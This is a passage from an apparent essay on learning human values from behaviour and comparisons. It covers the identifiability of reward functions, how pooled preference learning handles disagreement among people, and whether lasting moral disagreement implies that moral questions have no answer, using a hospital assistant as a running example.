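Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the discount factor changes. In the surgery example, suppose the learner plans with γ = 0.8. Under the original values, preparing is worth −1 + 0.8 × 8 = 5.4, which is still better than operating now. Under the shaped values, preparing is worth −10 + 0.8 × 18 = 4.4, so operating now is better.

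### What more environments can remove

In these examples, the learner could tell the competing reward functions apart if it could watch doctors use both versions of the drug, or watch people with each of the two discount factors.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this precise for a variant of the softmax model in which rewards depend on the situation and the action. They first show how much a single environment leaves open. For any observed policy π and any function v that assigns a value to each situation, exactly one reward function fits both:

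R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ measures how noisy the choices are, like 1/β. The data determine π but not v, so any v fits them equally well. With ten situations and three actions in each, the learner has 30 rewards to find. The observed probabilities must sum to 1 in each situation, so they supply only 20 independent numbers, which leaves ten degrees of freedom.

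A second environment or discount factor usually removes all of this freedom except a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour. The condition is that the two cases differ enough. Write P̃ and γ̃ for the second case. Then

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

must have no solution in which both w and w̃ vary between situations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the case where two experts share an environment and differ only in how they discount.

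Passing this test is not enough in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that if the equations are close to having such a solution, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the rewards. The theorem also requires the experts to share one reward function, but two surgeons who discount differently may well differ in what they value too.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner design the environments. They separate *representational* unidentifiability, which concerns the unit and zero point of the reward scale, from *experimental* unidentifiability, which arises when the learner has seen too few environments. Experiments can remove the second kind but not the first, which matters no more than whether a price is in dollars or cents.

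In their maze example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and the path sometimes passes through square y. The agent may place no value on y, or it may like y but like x more. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls to make x so far away that an agent who likes y will settle for y.

A learner with complete control over the environment needs few experiments. It first runs a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst situations, offering the agent choices between many pairs at a time. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble on those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of situations to the permitted error. For 1,000 situations and an error of 1% of the reward range, about 27 experiments are enough.

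Amin and Singh consider such control unrealistic, so they also tested an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. Even though they assume an agent that always acts optimally, the best of the many single-maze methods they tried still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. Experiments on people's values are much more restricted. A hospital, for example, can't change its patients' chances of survival just to find out what its doctors care about.

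*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that even when a person actively tries to help the learner, the person's values remain ambiguous if the two work on only one task.

### When the model of people is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how people turn values into choices. Skalse and Abate also calculated how wrong a learner's model of this process can be before it causes errors. If the designers only want the best policy, the softmax model tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which people might take any action but are most likely to take the best ones. If the designers want the correct ranking of all policies, the only error it tolerates is a wrong β, which just rescales the rewards. A model that assumes people are optimal tolerates no error.

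Small errors about the discount factor or the environment are much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny one can lead the learner to infer a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. They prove a similar result for tiny errors in the observed behaviour, but concede that their proof uses only people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes, who are probably rare.

The discount factor is a likely source of error, because people don't seem to have a constant one. Behavioural research suggests that they discount *hyperbolically*, weighting a reward after t steps by 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ, which can make them change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30.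 With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so joining and exercising looks better than staying at home. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The same values can now produce three different behaviours. A *resolute* person joins and exercises, a *naïve* person joins and then goes home, and a *sophisticated* person foresees going home and never joins. Knowing the person's type and exactly how they discount does not remove the ambiguity. In almost any environment, some reward functions that predict identical behaviour have different best policies under a constant discount factor, unless that factor happens to match the person's own discount for the first step. Watching impatient people therefore does not give a learner enough information to plan for them consistently.

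### Planners and rewards

If the designers drop their model of people, the learner must infer one along with the values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this inference fails no matter how many environments the learner observes people in.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one can define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward.

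Suppose the staff always treat the sickest patient first. Several explanations fit perfectly:

- They are rational, and want to treat the sickest first.
- They want nothing at all, and follow a fixed habit.
- They are perfectly *anti*-rational. They want to treat the sickest last and always do the opposite of what would achieve it.

Watching the staff in other hospitals doesn't help, because each explanation can also account for what they would do there. Richer feedback doesn't help by itself either, because answering a question is also an action, and an anti-rational person would answer wrongly. The theorems about comparisons avoid this problem only because the Bradley-Terry formula already assumes that people tend to pick what they prefer.

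The possible loss is large. The regret of a policy under R is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy chosen. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. This is because a policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the values of the best and worst policies under R. If that gap is 10, one of the two regrets is at least 5. Since behaviour excludes neither R nor −R, the learner can't rule out that loss. The bound is for the worst case, so a learner with good reasons to favour R over −R need not expect to lose so much.

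### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the simplicity of a planner-reward pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the policy. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, and can't be much shorter than the shortest one.
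2. The absurd pairs are only slightly longer than that. Given the policy, a few lines of code define a planner that always follows it, or a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
3. A sensible pair probably needs much more. It must specify how strong each human bias is, and for which decisions. Psychologists have found, for instance, that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

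A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program. If the sensible pair needs 100 more bits than an absurd one, the odds against it start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. More data doesn't change these odds, because both pairs predict the data equally well.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating values from mistakes. The first two steps depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written as a single character. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't be used to tell whether people want something or its opposite. For any sensible pair (p, R), let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same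 behaviour and is about equally simple.

### What assumptions about people can restore

People routinely infer what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough for a learner to infer the rest.

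A small assumption can let the hospital assistant find out whether L or W is true. Suppose these are the only possible values, and its designers give a 99% probability to staff tending to choose what they prefer and 1% to staff tending to choose the opposite (a negative β). The agreeing question, which was useless before, now reveals the sign of β. In that question, L and W both favour the sicker patient, who would also gain more years, so staff who usually pick the other patient must be choosing against their values.

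Another hypothesis is that the staff want to save the *fewest* life-years. With a negative β, it predicts the same answers to every question as L does with a positive β. If the two versions of L were equally likely at the start, then even after unlimited answers in favour of life-years, the odds in favour of L would be the same 99 to 1 that the designers set for a positive β. The assistant can be certain only if the designers rule out either malice or perverse choice in advance.

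More detailed assumptions about behaviour can correct for particular biases. Researchers have built models of short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting into reward learners. Skalse and Abate's 2024 review cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. It also cites an attempt to learn the model of behaviour from data, but this ran into serious practical difficulties. Even with a better model, someone still has to decide which departures from a goal count as mistakes and which show that the person had a different goal.

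Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help distinguish values that lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She calls, matching Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. The calculation behind her call differs between the two cases, so an observer who could read it could tell them apart. But the observer would first need to know which parts of the calculation represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, and those parts are not labeled in a human brain.

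## What can disagreement in people's answers tell the learner?

So far the hospital assistant has treated the staff as if they shared one set of values. Suppose instead that they disagree about the discriminating question, which sets life-years against severity. Sixty percent of the staff always pick patient A, who would gain more years, and 40% always pick patient B, who is sicker. The assistant receives the answers without names and pools them.

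After 60 answers for A and 40 for B, the assistant's odds in favour of L (save the most life-years) over W (treat the worst-off first) are 4⁶⁰ / 4⁴⁰ = 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. L predicts an 80 to 20 split and W predicts the reverse, so neither matches the answers, but L comes closer. The assistant is now practically certain of what "the staff" want, although 40% of them want something else. It therefore adopts policy l, which scores 10 for people who hold L and 0 for people who hold W, an average of 6. The compromise policy would have scored 7 for everyone.

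A more flexible learner has the same problem. If it can fit any difference in reward between A and B, its Bradley-Terry estimate of that difference converges to ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. The standard error is 1/√(n × 0.6 × 0.4), which is about 0.02 after 10,000 answers. But the learner has treated the whole disagreement as aleatoric, as if each member of staff picked A at random 60% of the time, and nobody at this hospital does that. More answers make the estimate more precise without correcting this mistake.

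With three or more options, pooling answers from people with different values can produce choices that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot fit. Suppose half the staff value treatment X 4 points above both Y and Z, and the other half value X and Y equally, 4 points above Z. Together, the staff choose X over Y 74% of the time, Y over Z 74% of the time, and X over Z 98% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model that matches the first two figures predicts 89% for the third. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a population consists of groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no richer reward function can remove. Designers can therefore treat a bad fit as a possible sign that people's values differ, though a mistaken model of noise could also cause it.

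### What a pooled learner measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what pooled learning converges to when there is *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the learner can't see, such as who is answering. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward function. With unlimited data, the method ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset.

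If everyone has the same values, the Borda count ranks responses by reward. If people's values differ, its ranking may not match the ranking by average reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses. The last column comes from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the rewards, assuming that each response is equally common in the dataset.

| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Average reward | Borda count |
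|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.524 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.507 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.468 |

The second response has the highest average, but the first has the highest Borda count. Group 2 prefers the second response to the first by 6 points, and group 1 prefers the first by 5. At these margins, each group almost always chooses the one it prefers (99.8% and 99.3% of the time), so the two groups nearly cancel out and the extra point has little effect on the Borda count. The comparisons with the third response then decide the ranking.

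The winner also depends on how the designers collected the data, even when the data is unlimited. When the first two responses are equally common, the second wins if the third makes up 2% of the dataset, but the first wins if the third makes up 4%. Noisier answers can again be more informative, though. When Shirali and colleagues halve people's reliability in the equally sampled case, the second response wins.

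In their second example, one third of users strongly want long summaries (rewards of 4 for long, 1 for medium and 0 for short), one third strongly want short ones (the reverse), and one third slightly prefer medium ones (1 for medium and 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Yet the Borda count is 0.502 for medium and 0.499 for the other two, so the learner favours a length that nobody strongly wants. The margin is so small that a learner would need a great many comparisons to detect it.

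Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens with real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average reward favoured "not at all likely", while the Borda count favoured the next mildest option, which was each group's second or third choice. A modest change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. They selected this question for the purpose, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

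### Why the average stays hidden

These comparisons treat the average reward as the right target. Shirali and colleagues defend that choice by proving that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards (plus a constant) rank options the same way after the same number is added to all of one person's rewards. Adding 10, for example, doesn't change any of that person's choices. It raises every option's average by the same amount, so the ranking by average stays the same, but it can change which option is best for the worst-off person. Equal weights are the natural default.

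But they also show that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. An example with one pair of options, A and B, shows why. In one hospital, everyone picks A 60% of the time, so each person's reward difference is 0.405 in favour of A. In another, three quarters of the staff pick A 80% of the time, a difference of 1.39 in favour of A, and the remaining quarter pick it once in a thousand times, a difference of 6.91 in favour of B. The second hospital's pooled answers are also 60% for A, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.60. Yet its average reward difference is 0.75 × 1.39 − 0.25 × 6.91 = −0.69, which favours B. The two hospitals therefore can't be distinguished by anonymous answers, however many the learner collects.

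Even the true average depends on the assumption that people are equally prone to mistakes. If the opposed quarter simply answer more carefully, they may not feel more strongly than their colleagues do.

### Three hospitals that look like a fair coin

A learner may not need the average if it can find out what kind of disagreement it faces. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines how much anonymous answers reveal about the kind of disagreement, without relying on the Bradley-Terry formula or any other model of reward. It assumes that each person has a stable type, and that a person of a given type would pick A, pick B, or do neither when faced with a given question. "Neither" covers abstaining, refusing, calling it a tie and finding the options incomparable.

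Count A as +1, B as −1 and neither as 0. For a type z, let m(z) be the average answer and a(z) the probability of answering neither. Three quantities then describe the whole population:

- *Aggregate preference*, μ, is the average of m(z) over people.
- *Persistent disagreement*, τ, is the variance of m(z) between people. It leaves out any randomness within one person's answers.
- *Non-binary mass*, α, is the average of a(z), the share of answers that would be neither A nor B.

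Most surveys force a choice. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people who would have answered neither then toss a fair coin, so the probability of seeing A is (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous answers therefore reveal μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The second limit follows from the definitions. Someone who answers "neither" with probability a(z) has an average answer m(z) no further from zero than 1 − a(z), so m(z)² is also at most 1 − a(z). Averaging over people gives τ + μ² ≤ 1 − α. For the 60 to 40 split, μ is 0.2, so α could be anything from 0 to 0.8. If α is zero, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

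The ambiguity is widest when the answers split evenly. Saravanan and colleagues describe three populations that produce the same 50 to 50 result:

| Population | τ | α | Pooled answers for A | Same person agrees with their earlier answer | Picks "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
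| Nobody would pick either | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The learner should respond differently to each of the three populations. It can average out the noise in the first, it could treat different people differently in the second, and it should ask a better question or hold back in the third. If the learner sees only anonymous forced choices, any test for telling two of these populations apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

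People disagree for reasons other than carelessness. As Saravanan and colleagues note, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators of datasets used to train language models often disagreed because the task was underspecified, because they liked different styles of response, or because a response was a refusal. Some of these disagreements would persist if the same people answered again, even though they aren't about values. A high τ therefore shows that people differ in some stable way, but they may differ only in how they read the instructions. It also doesn't show whether a lasting moral disagreement has a right answer.

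### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions identify τ because a person's stable type affects both answers, while randomness affects each separately. If Y₁ and Y₂ are two answers from one person, the average of Y₁Y₂ over people is μ² + τ. Subtracting μ², which the pooled answers supply, leaves τ. An equivalent formula is

τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between two answers from one person)

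where "disagreement" means the probability that the two answers differ.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected the kind of data this formula needs. They asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs, shuffling the order of the patients and their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

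One controversial pair split the answers 53 to 47. From the published averages and their spread, one can estimate that two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time, against 50% for answers from two different people. The formula gives a τ of about 0.6, so much of the nearly even split was stable disagreement between people. The limit above also implies that at most about 40% of the answers could have come from people who would have picked neither. These are rough estimates from a small sample, and τ would look too high if participants remembered their earlier answers.

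The rest of the variation fits the idea that people waver when a choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that people's answers on controversial pairs were more stable when their own weights put the two patients further apart (a correlation of 0.43). But some of the variation may come from people changing how they decide. The researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with 89% for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule.

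Linking answers to people also helps with the average reward. Shirali and colleagues show that designers can partly correct direct preference optimisation if each comparison comes with a second one from the same user. If every group answers every comparison, a corrected method finds the best policy with enough data, but it uses only the comparisons on which all groups agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method can use the rest and still be guaranteed to find the best policy. Designers can instead train separate reward models for different people, but this takes more resources.

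### Letting people decline to choose

If people can also answer "neither", the learner can determine α as the share who do and μ as the share who pick A minus the share who pick B. These answers do not determine τ, so the learner needs both repeated questions and the extra option to determine all three quantities.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested the effect of such an option. They asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the second could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%). In one case, the patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. Participants who had to choose a patient overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most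 of those who could flip a coin preferred to do so.

The results contradict the fair-coin assumption. Splitting the 275 undecided answers evenly would give the more popular patient 77% of the total, but the forced group chose that patient 83% of the time. To explain the gap, about 71% of undecided people would have to pick the more popular patient when forced, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. Saravanan and colleagues show that if how undecided people lean is unknown, even μ is no longer identifiable and could differ from the observed average by as much as α. Forced choices can therefore exaggerate a majority as well as hide the undecided.

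A coin flip can also mean different things. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. A model in which people flip when the patients seem nearly equal fit best for 27% of them, and a model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving fit best for 21%. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare" would let a learner measure the share of each, if people used the buttons as intended.

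### A simulated test of what to do next

Saravanan and colleagues then tested whether a learner could use these quantities to choose a response. They created 360 artificial questions, 120 of each kind. In the first kind, both τ and α were 0.02, and the right response was to average out the noise. In the second, τ was 0.35 and the learner should personalise. In the third, α was 0.35 and it should ask again or abstain. All three kinds used the same values of μ, so their pooled answers looked alike. The learner saw 512 forced answers to each question. It also saw between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, answers with a "neither" option, or both.

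With forced answers alone, the learner always averaged, which is right for one question in three. Repeats let it find the questions that called for personalising, but it mistook the third kind for noise. The "neither" option let it find the third kind but not the ones that called for personalising. With only one of these additions, the learner could get at most two thirds of the questions right. It needed both to reliably recover all three responses.

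The researchers generated synthetic data from the model's own assumptions, including the fair coin, so the test confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about real annotators. Their formula requires about 20,000 repeated pairs per question for a 95% guarantee of getting all 360 questions right. That bound is conservative, and fewer pairs would probably be enough, but surveys rarely ask the same person a question twice.

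### Language models that hide the disagreement

A system trained on human answers can hide people's disagreement from its users. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues put 14 kidney questions from McElfresh's survey to language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and ran each model 60 times. Of the human answers, 17.3% went against the majority for that question, but for eight models, only 0.2% to 6.2% of answers went against the model's own most common choice.

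A model that must name one patient may do best to name the same one each time, so concentrated answers are not necessarily wrong. But a doctor who consults only the model would not learn that about one person in six disagrees. The models also often disagreed with the human majority on Boerstler's controversial pairs, though they matched it on the uncontroversial ones.

When Dickerson and colleagues added the coin flip, the models rarely used it, and people used it far more. Rewording the option, such as to "I need more information", made little difference for most models. The researchers then trained four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. With the coin flip available, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models had learned that people are often undecided, but not when. More than 60% of their flips came where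 the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Newer models may do better.

### What response times could add

Designers who ask people repeated questions have to track who answered. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues propose recording how long each answer takes (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026). This works even if every person is anonymous and answers only once.

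They rely on the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of decisions in psychology. A person's leaning starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average drift v towards the option they prefer. They choose A when it reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. The drift equals the difference in reward between the options, so people with strong preferences tend to decide quickly. Without the decision times, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)) of choosing A.

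Response times would distinguish the two hospitals whose pooled answers were both 60% for A. In the hospital where everyone has the same mild preference, answers for A and B take equally long on average. In the other, the quarter who strongly oppose A answer about three times as fast as their colleagues and give most of the answers for B. Answers for B therefore take about 58% as long on average as answers for A, which is evidence that the minority feels more strongly.

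Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. Adding the weights of the A answers, subtracting those of the B answers and dividing by the number of answers gives an unbiased estimate of the average preference. The weights depend on the boundary b, which they estimate from how rare very fast answers are. In simulations and on an existing dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, their method did as well as one that was given the boundary. A method that used only the choices levelled off at a biased estimate.

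The proof requires everyone to have the same boundary, so it again assumes that people are equally careful. A cautious person with a distant boundary answers slowly and consistently, and a learner could mistake the slowness for indifference. Reading time is another complication, especially when the options are long texts. The researchers discuss adjustments for both.

Boerstler's kidney data offer some support for the link between speed and strength of preference. On the pair that split 53 to 47, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. But across individuals, the correlation between response time and stability on the controversial pairs was only −0.16. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, so nobody has tested the method on the comparisons its inventors designed it for.

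## Does lasting moral disagreement show that some questions have no answer?

By asking the same people twice, a learner can find out that a hospital's staff really do differ over life-years and severity, but not whether either side is right. This has not mattered so far because L and W were hypotheses about what the staff want, and there is a fact about what each person wants even if there are no moral facts.

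Designers may want the assistant to treat patients in the *right* order, and to use the staff's answers only as evidence of what that order is. L now means that saving the most life-years is right, and W means that treating the worst-off first is right. Some philosophers argue that questions like this have no answer, because careful people have disagreed about them for so long. If so, there is no right order for the assistant to find.

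### How long the disagreement lasts

Professional philosophers are a good test case because they know each other's arguments and have had years to think about them. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) compares the views of philosophers at about a hundred leading departments in 2009 with the views of philosophers at a similar group of departments in 2020. One question was about theories of right action. *Deontology* judges actions by duties and rights, *consequentialism* by their results, and *virtue ethics* by the character they express.

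| Theory favoured | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Other | 32.3% | 38.0% |

"Other" includes people who accepted several theories or skipped the question. Its growth is hard to interpret because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers. Still, none of the three theories gained support in eleven years.

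Philosophers agree more about some particular cases. In a wider 2020 sample, 74% thought capital punishment impermissible and 17% thought it permissible, but they split 48% to 45% on eating meat.

Moral opinion sometimes converges. Many ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible, and Americans were still fighting over it in the 1860s, but hardly anyone defends it now. *Moral realists*, who believe in objective moral truths, often cite such convergence as evidence. In *Moral Disagreement* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), Folke Tersman warns that a theory without moral truths might explain the convergence equally well. The history of slavery therefore shows that a very old disagreement can end, but not that it ended because people discovered a truth.

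### The argument from disagreement

The argument has two premises and a conclusion about learning:

1. People continue to disagree about some moral questions even when they are informed and careful.
2. The best explanation is that no fact settles those questions.
3. Therefore nobody can settle them by learning more.

The disagreement in premise 1 must be what Tersman calls *radical*, meaning it would persist even in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Otherwise it might end once people knew more or thought harder.

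One well-known possible example of lasting moral disagreement is between white Southerners and Northerners in the United States over how to respond to insults. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed the higher rates of some kinds of violence among white Southerners to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many settlers of the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for retaliation made cattle theft less likely. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that ignorance of the facts does not plausibly explain this difference in values. They admit that their case is tentative, and critics reply that Northerners and Southerners might agree after more systematic reflection.

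Realists often trace moral disputes to disputes about non-moral facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. Enoch (2008), himself a realist, doubts in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that this explains all moral disagreement. He thinks a Nazi would be very unlikely to accept human rights just by learning about the physiology of pain. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, also criticises the idea that ignorance of non-moral facts explains many false moral beliefs.

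In 1984, Derek Parfit gave realists a different reason for hope, arguing that it was too early to give up on moral convergence because people had pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time.

Even philosophers may be far from ideal circumstances. Bourget and Chalmers asked them whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Among those who picked an answer about diverting the trolley, 89% would divert it when the two problems came in one order, and 78% when they came in the other. Tersman adds that philosophers don't agree on what counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking, so any confident estimate of the amount of radical disagreement is premature. Premise 1 is probably true of some disputes, but it is hard to establish for any particular one.

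J. L. Mackie gave the classic defence of premise 2 in 1977. He argued that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, but moral codes differ because ways of life do. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Tersman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people could get their moral views in this way whether or not there are moral facts. Mackie's explanation therefore removes one possible reason to believe in moral facts, but doesn't give a direct reason to deny them.

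Enoch offers other explanations of moral disagreement that are compatible with moral facts, and gives special weight to self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people should give almost all their money to famine relief. If they are right, most people have a strong financial motive not to recognize it. Self-interest also explains why mathematicians, who usually have little at stake in a theorem, disagree less, and why it was the South that defended slavery. It explains some other disputes less well, since it is hard to see what a philosopher gains by being a deontologist.

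John Rawls's account fits those abstract disputes better. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he wrote that the evidence is often complex, moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly because they have lived different lives. He called these difficulties the burdens of judgment. Reasonable people would therefore keep disagreeing whether or not there was a fact to find. Enoch notes that Rawls explicitly denied in 1980 that such disagreement supports scepticism or relativism about morality.

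Premise 2 also has its own problems. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, people who are sure either way are mistaken, so the explanation implies more error than realism does. We would also expect careful people to notice the indeterminacy and become less sure. The argument may even undermine itself, because philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts. In the wider 2020 sample, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% rejected it or leaned against it. By the same reasoning, no fact would settle which side is right.

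Enoch concludes that how good the no-fact explanation looks depends partly on whether we already had reasons to believe in moral facts. That seems right, and it means the argument from disagreement can lend some support to a case against moral facts but can't make that case alone.

The last step fails even if both premises are true. A learner might discover that no fact settles a dispute, or that the answer depends on whose standards one applies. There could also be a fact that nobody can learn. Step 3 would then be true even though premise 2 was false.

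### Four readings of the same dispute

If the staff remain divided about L and W and the assistant gives each a probability of 0.5, the meaning of that number depends on the kind of dispute.

| Reading | What the 0.5 represents | Could the posterior concentrate? | Is this uncertainty about L and W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is mistaken, and evidence could show it | The chance that L is right, given the evidence so far | Yes, on the truth | Yes, and it is reducible |
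| There is a fact that nobody can reach | The designers' prior | Not with a correct likelihood | Yes, and it is irreducible |
| The answer is relative to a person or culture | Nothing definite, until someone says whose standards count | Yes, separately for each person or group | No, although the learner may be unsure what each person's standards are |
| The matter is indeterminate, or the options are incomparable | Nothing, because neither L nor W is true | Yes, but on something false | No, although the learner may be unsure whether the dispute is of this kind |

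On the first reading, the assistant can still learn from a permanent split. Suppose careful people judge such questions correctly 60% of the time, independently of each other. If 60 of them favour L and 40 favour W, the odds for L rise by a factor of (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300. With enough people, a lasting 60 to 40 split would make the assistant practically certain of L.

That certainty depends entirely on the assumption about accuracy. If people do no better than chance, their answers are no evidence of what is right. If they all learned their views from the same teachers, a hundred answers may provide no more evidence than a few independent ones. Designers cannot tell from the answers alone how accurate people's moral judgments are, so they have to assume it, much as they have to assume that people tend to choose what they want.

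Few realists would welcome the second reading. Russ Shafer-Landau calls realism with inaccessible facts "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". But it is the only one of the four readings under which the assistant's uncertainty about L and W is irreducible in the strict sense.

On the third reading, when a nurse says it is right to treat the worst-off first, she may mean that her own standards require it. A surgeon who denies this, meaning that his standards do not require it, does not contradict her. Critics object that the two plainly disagree. Some relativists reply that the nurse and surgeon disagree in attitude, because they want different things done. Others say that both are judging the same claim, but its truth varies with the standards of whoever assesses it.

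Either way, the designers should have the assistant treat each person's standards as a separate question. If 60% of the staff have standards that favour life-years, 0.6 is a share of the staff, not the probability that L is true. Once the assistant knows everyone's standards, the remaining question, whose standards the hospital should follow, is about authority.

The fourth reading is the most dangerous for a learner that considers only L and W. Suppose the discriminating question has no answer, and people who have to choose between A and B do so as if by tossing a coin. L and W are then equally wrong, but each answer still shifts the odds between them by a factor of 4. After 10,000 answers, the numbers of As and Bs will typically differ by about a hundred, and a difference of only four is enough to make the assistant more than 99% sure of L or of W. The chance that it will be this sure of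 one of them, picked by luck, is therefore 98%.

Adding a third hypothesis, that neither view is right and people will split evenly, solves this problem. After about 37 answers, the evidence would typically favour it over each rival by 4,096 to 1. However, if the answers are anonymous, this case looks the same as one where half the staff firmly hold each view.

### When neither option is better

Philosophers have an argument for the fourth reading, called the *small-improvement argument*, that needs only one person's judgements and so does not depend on disagreement between people.

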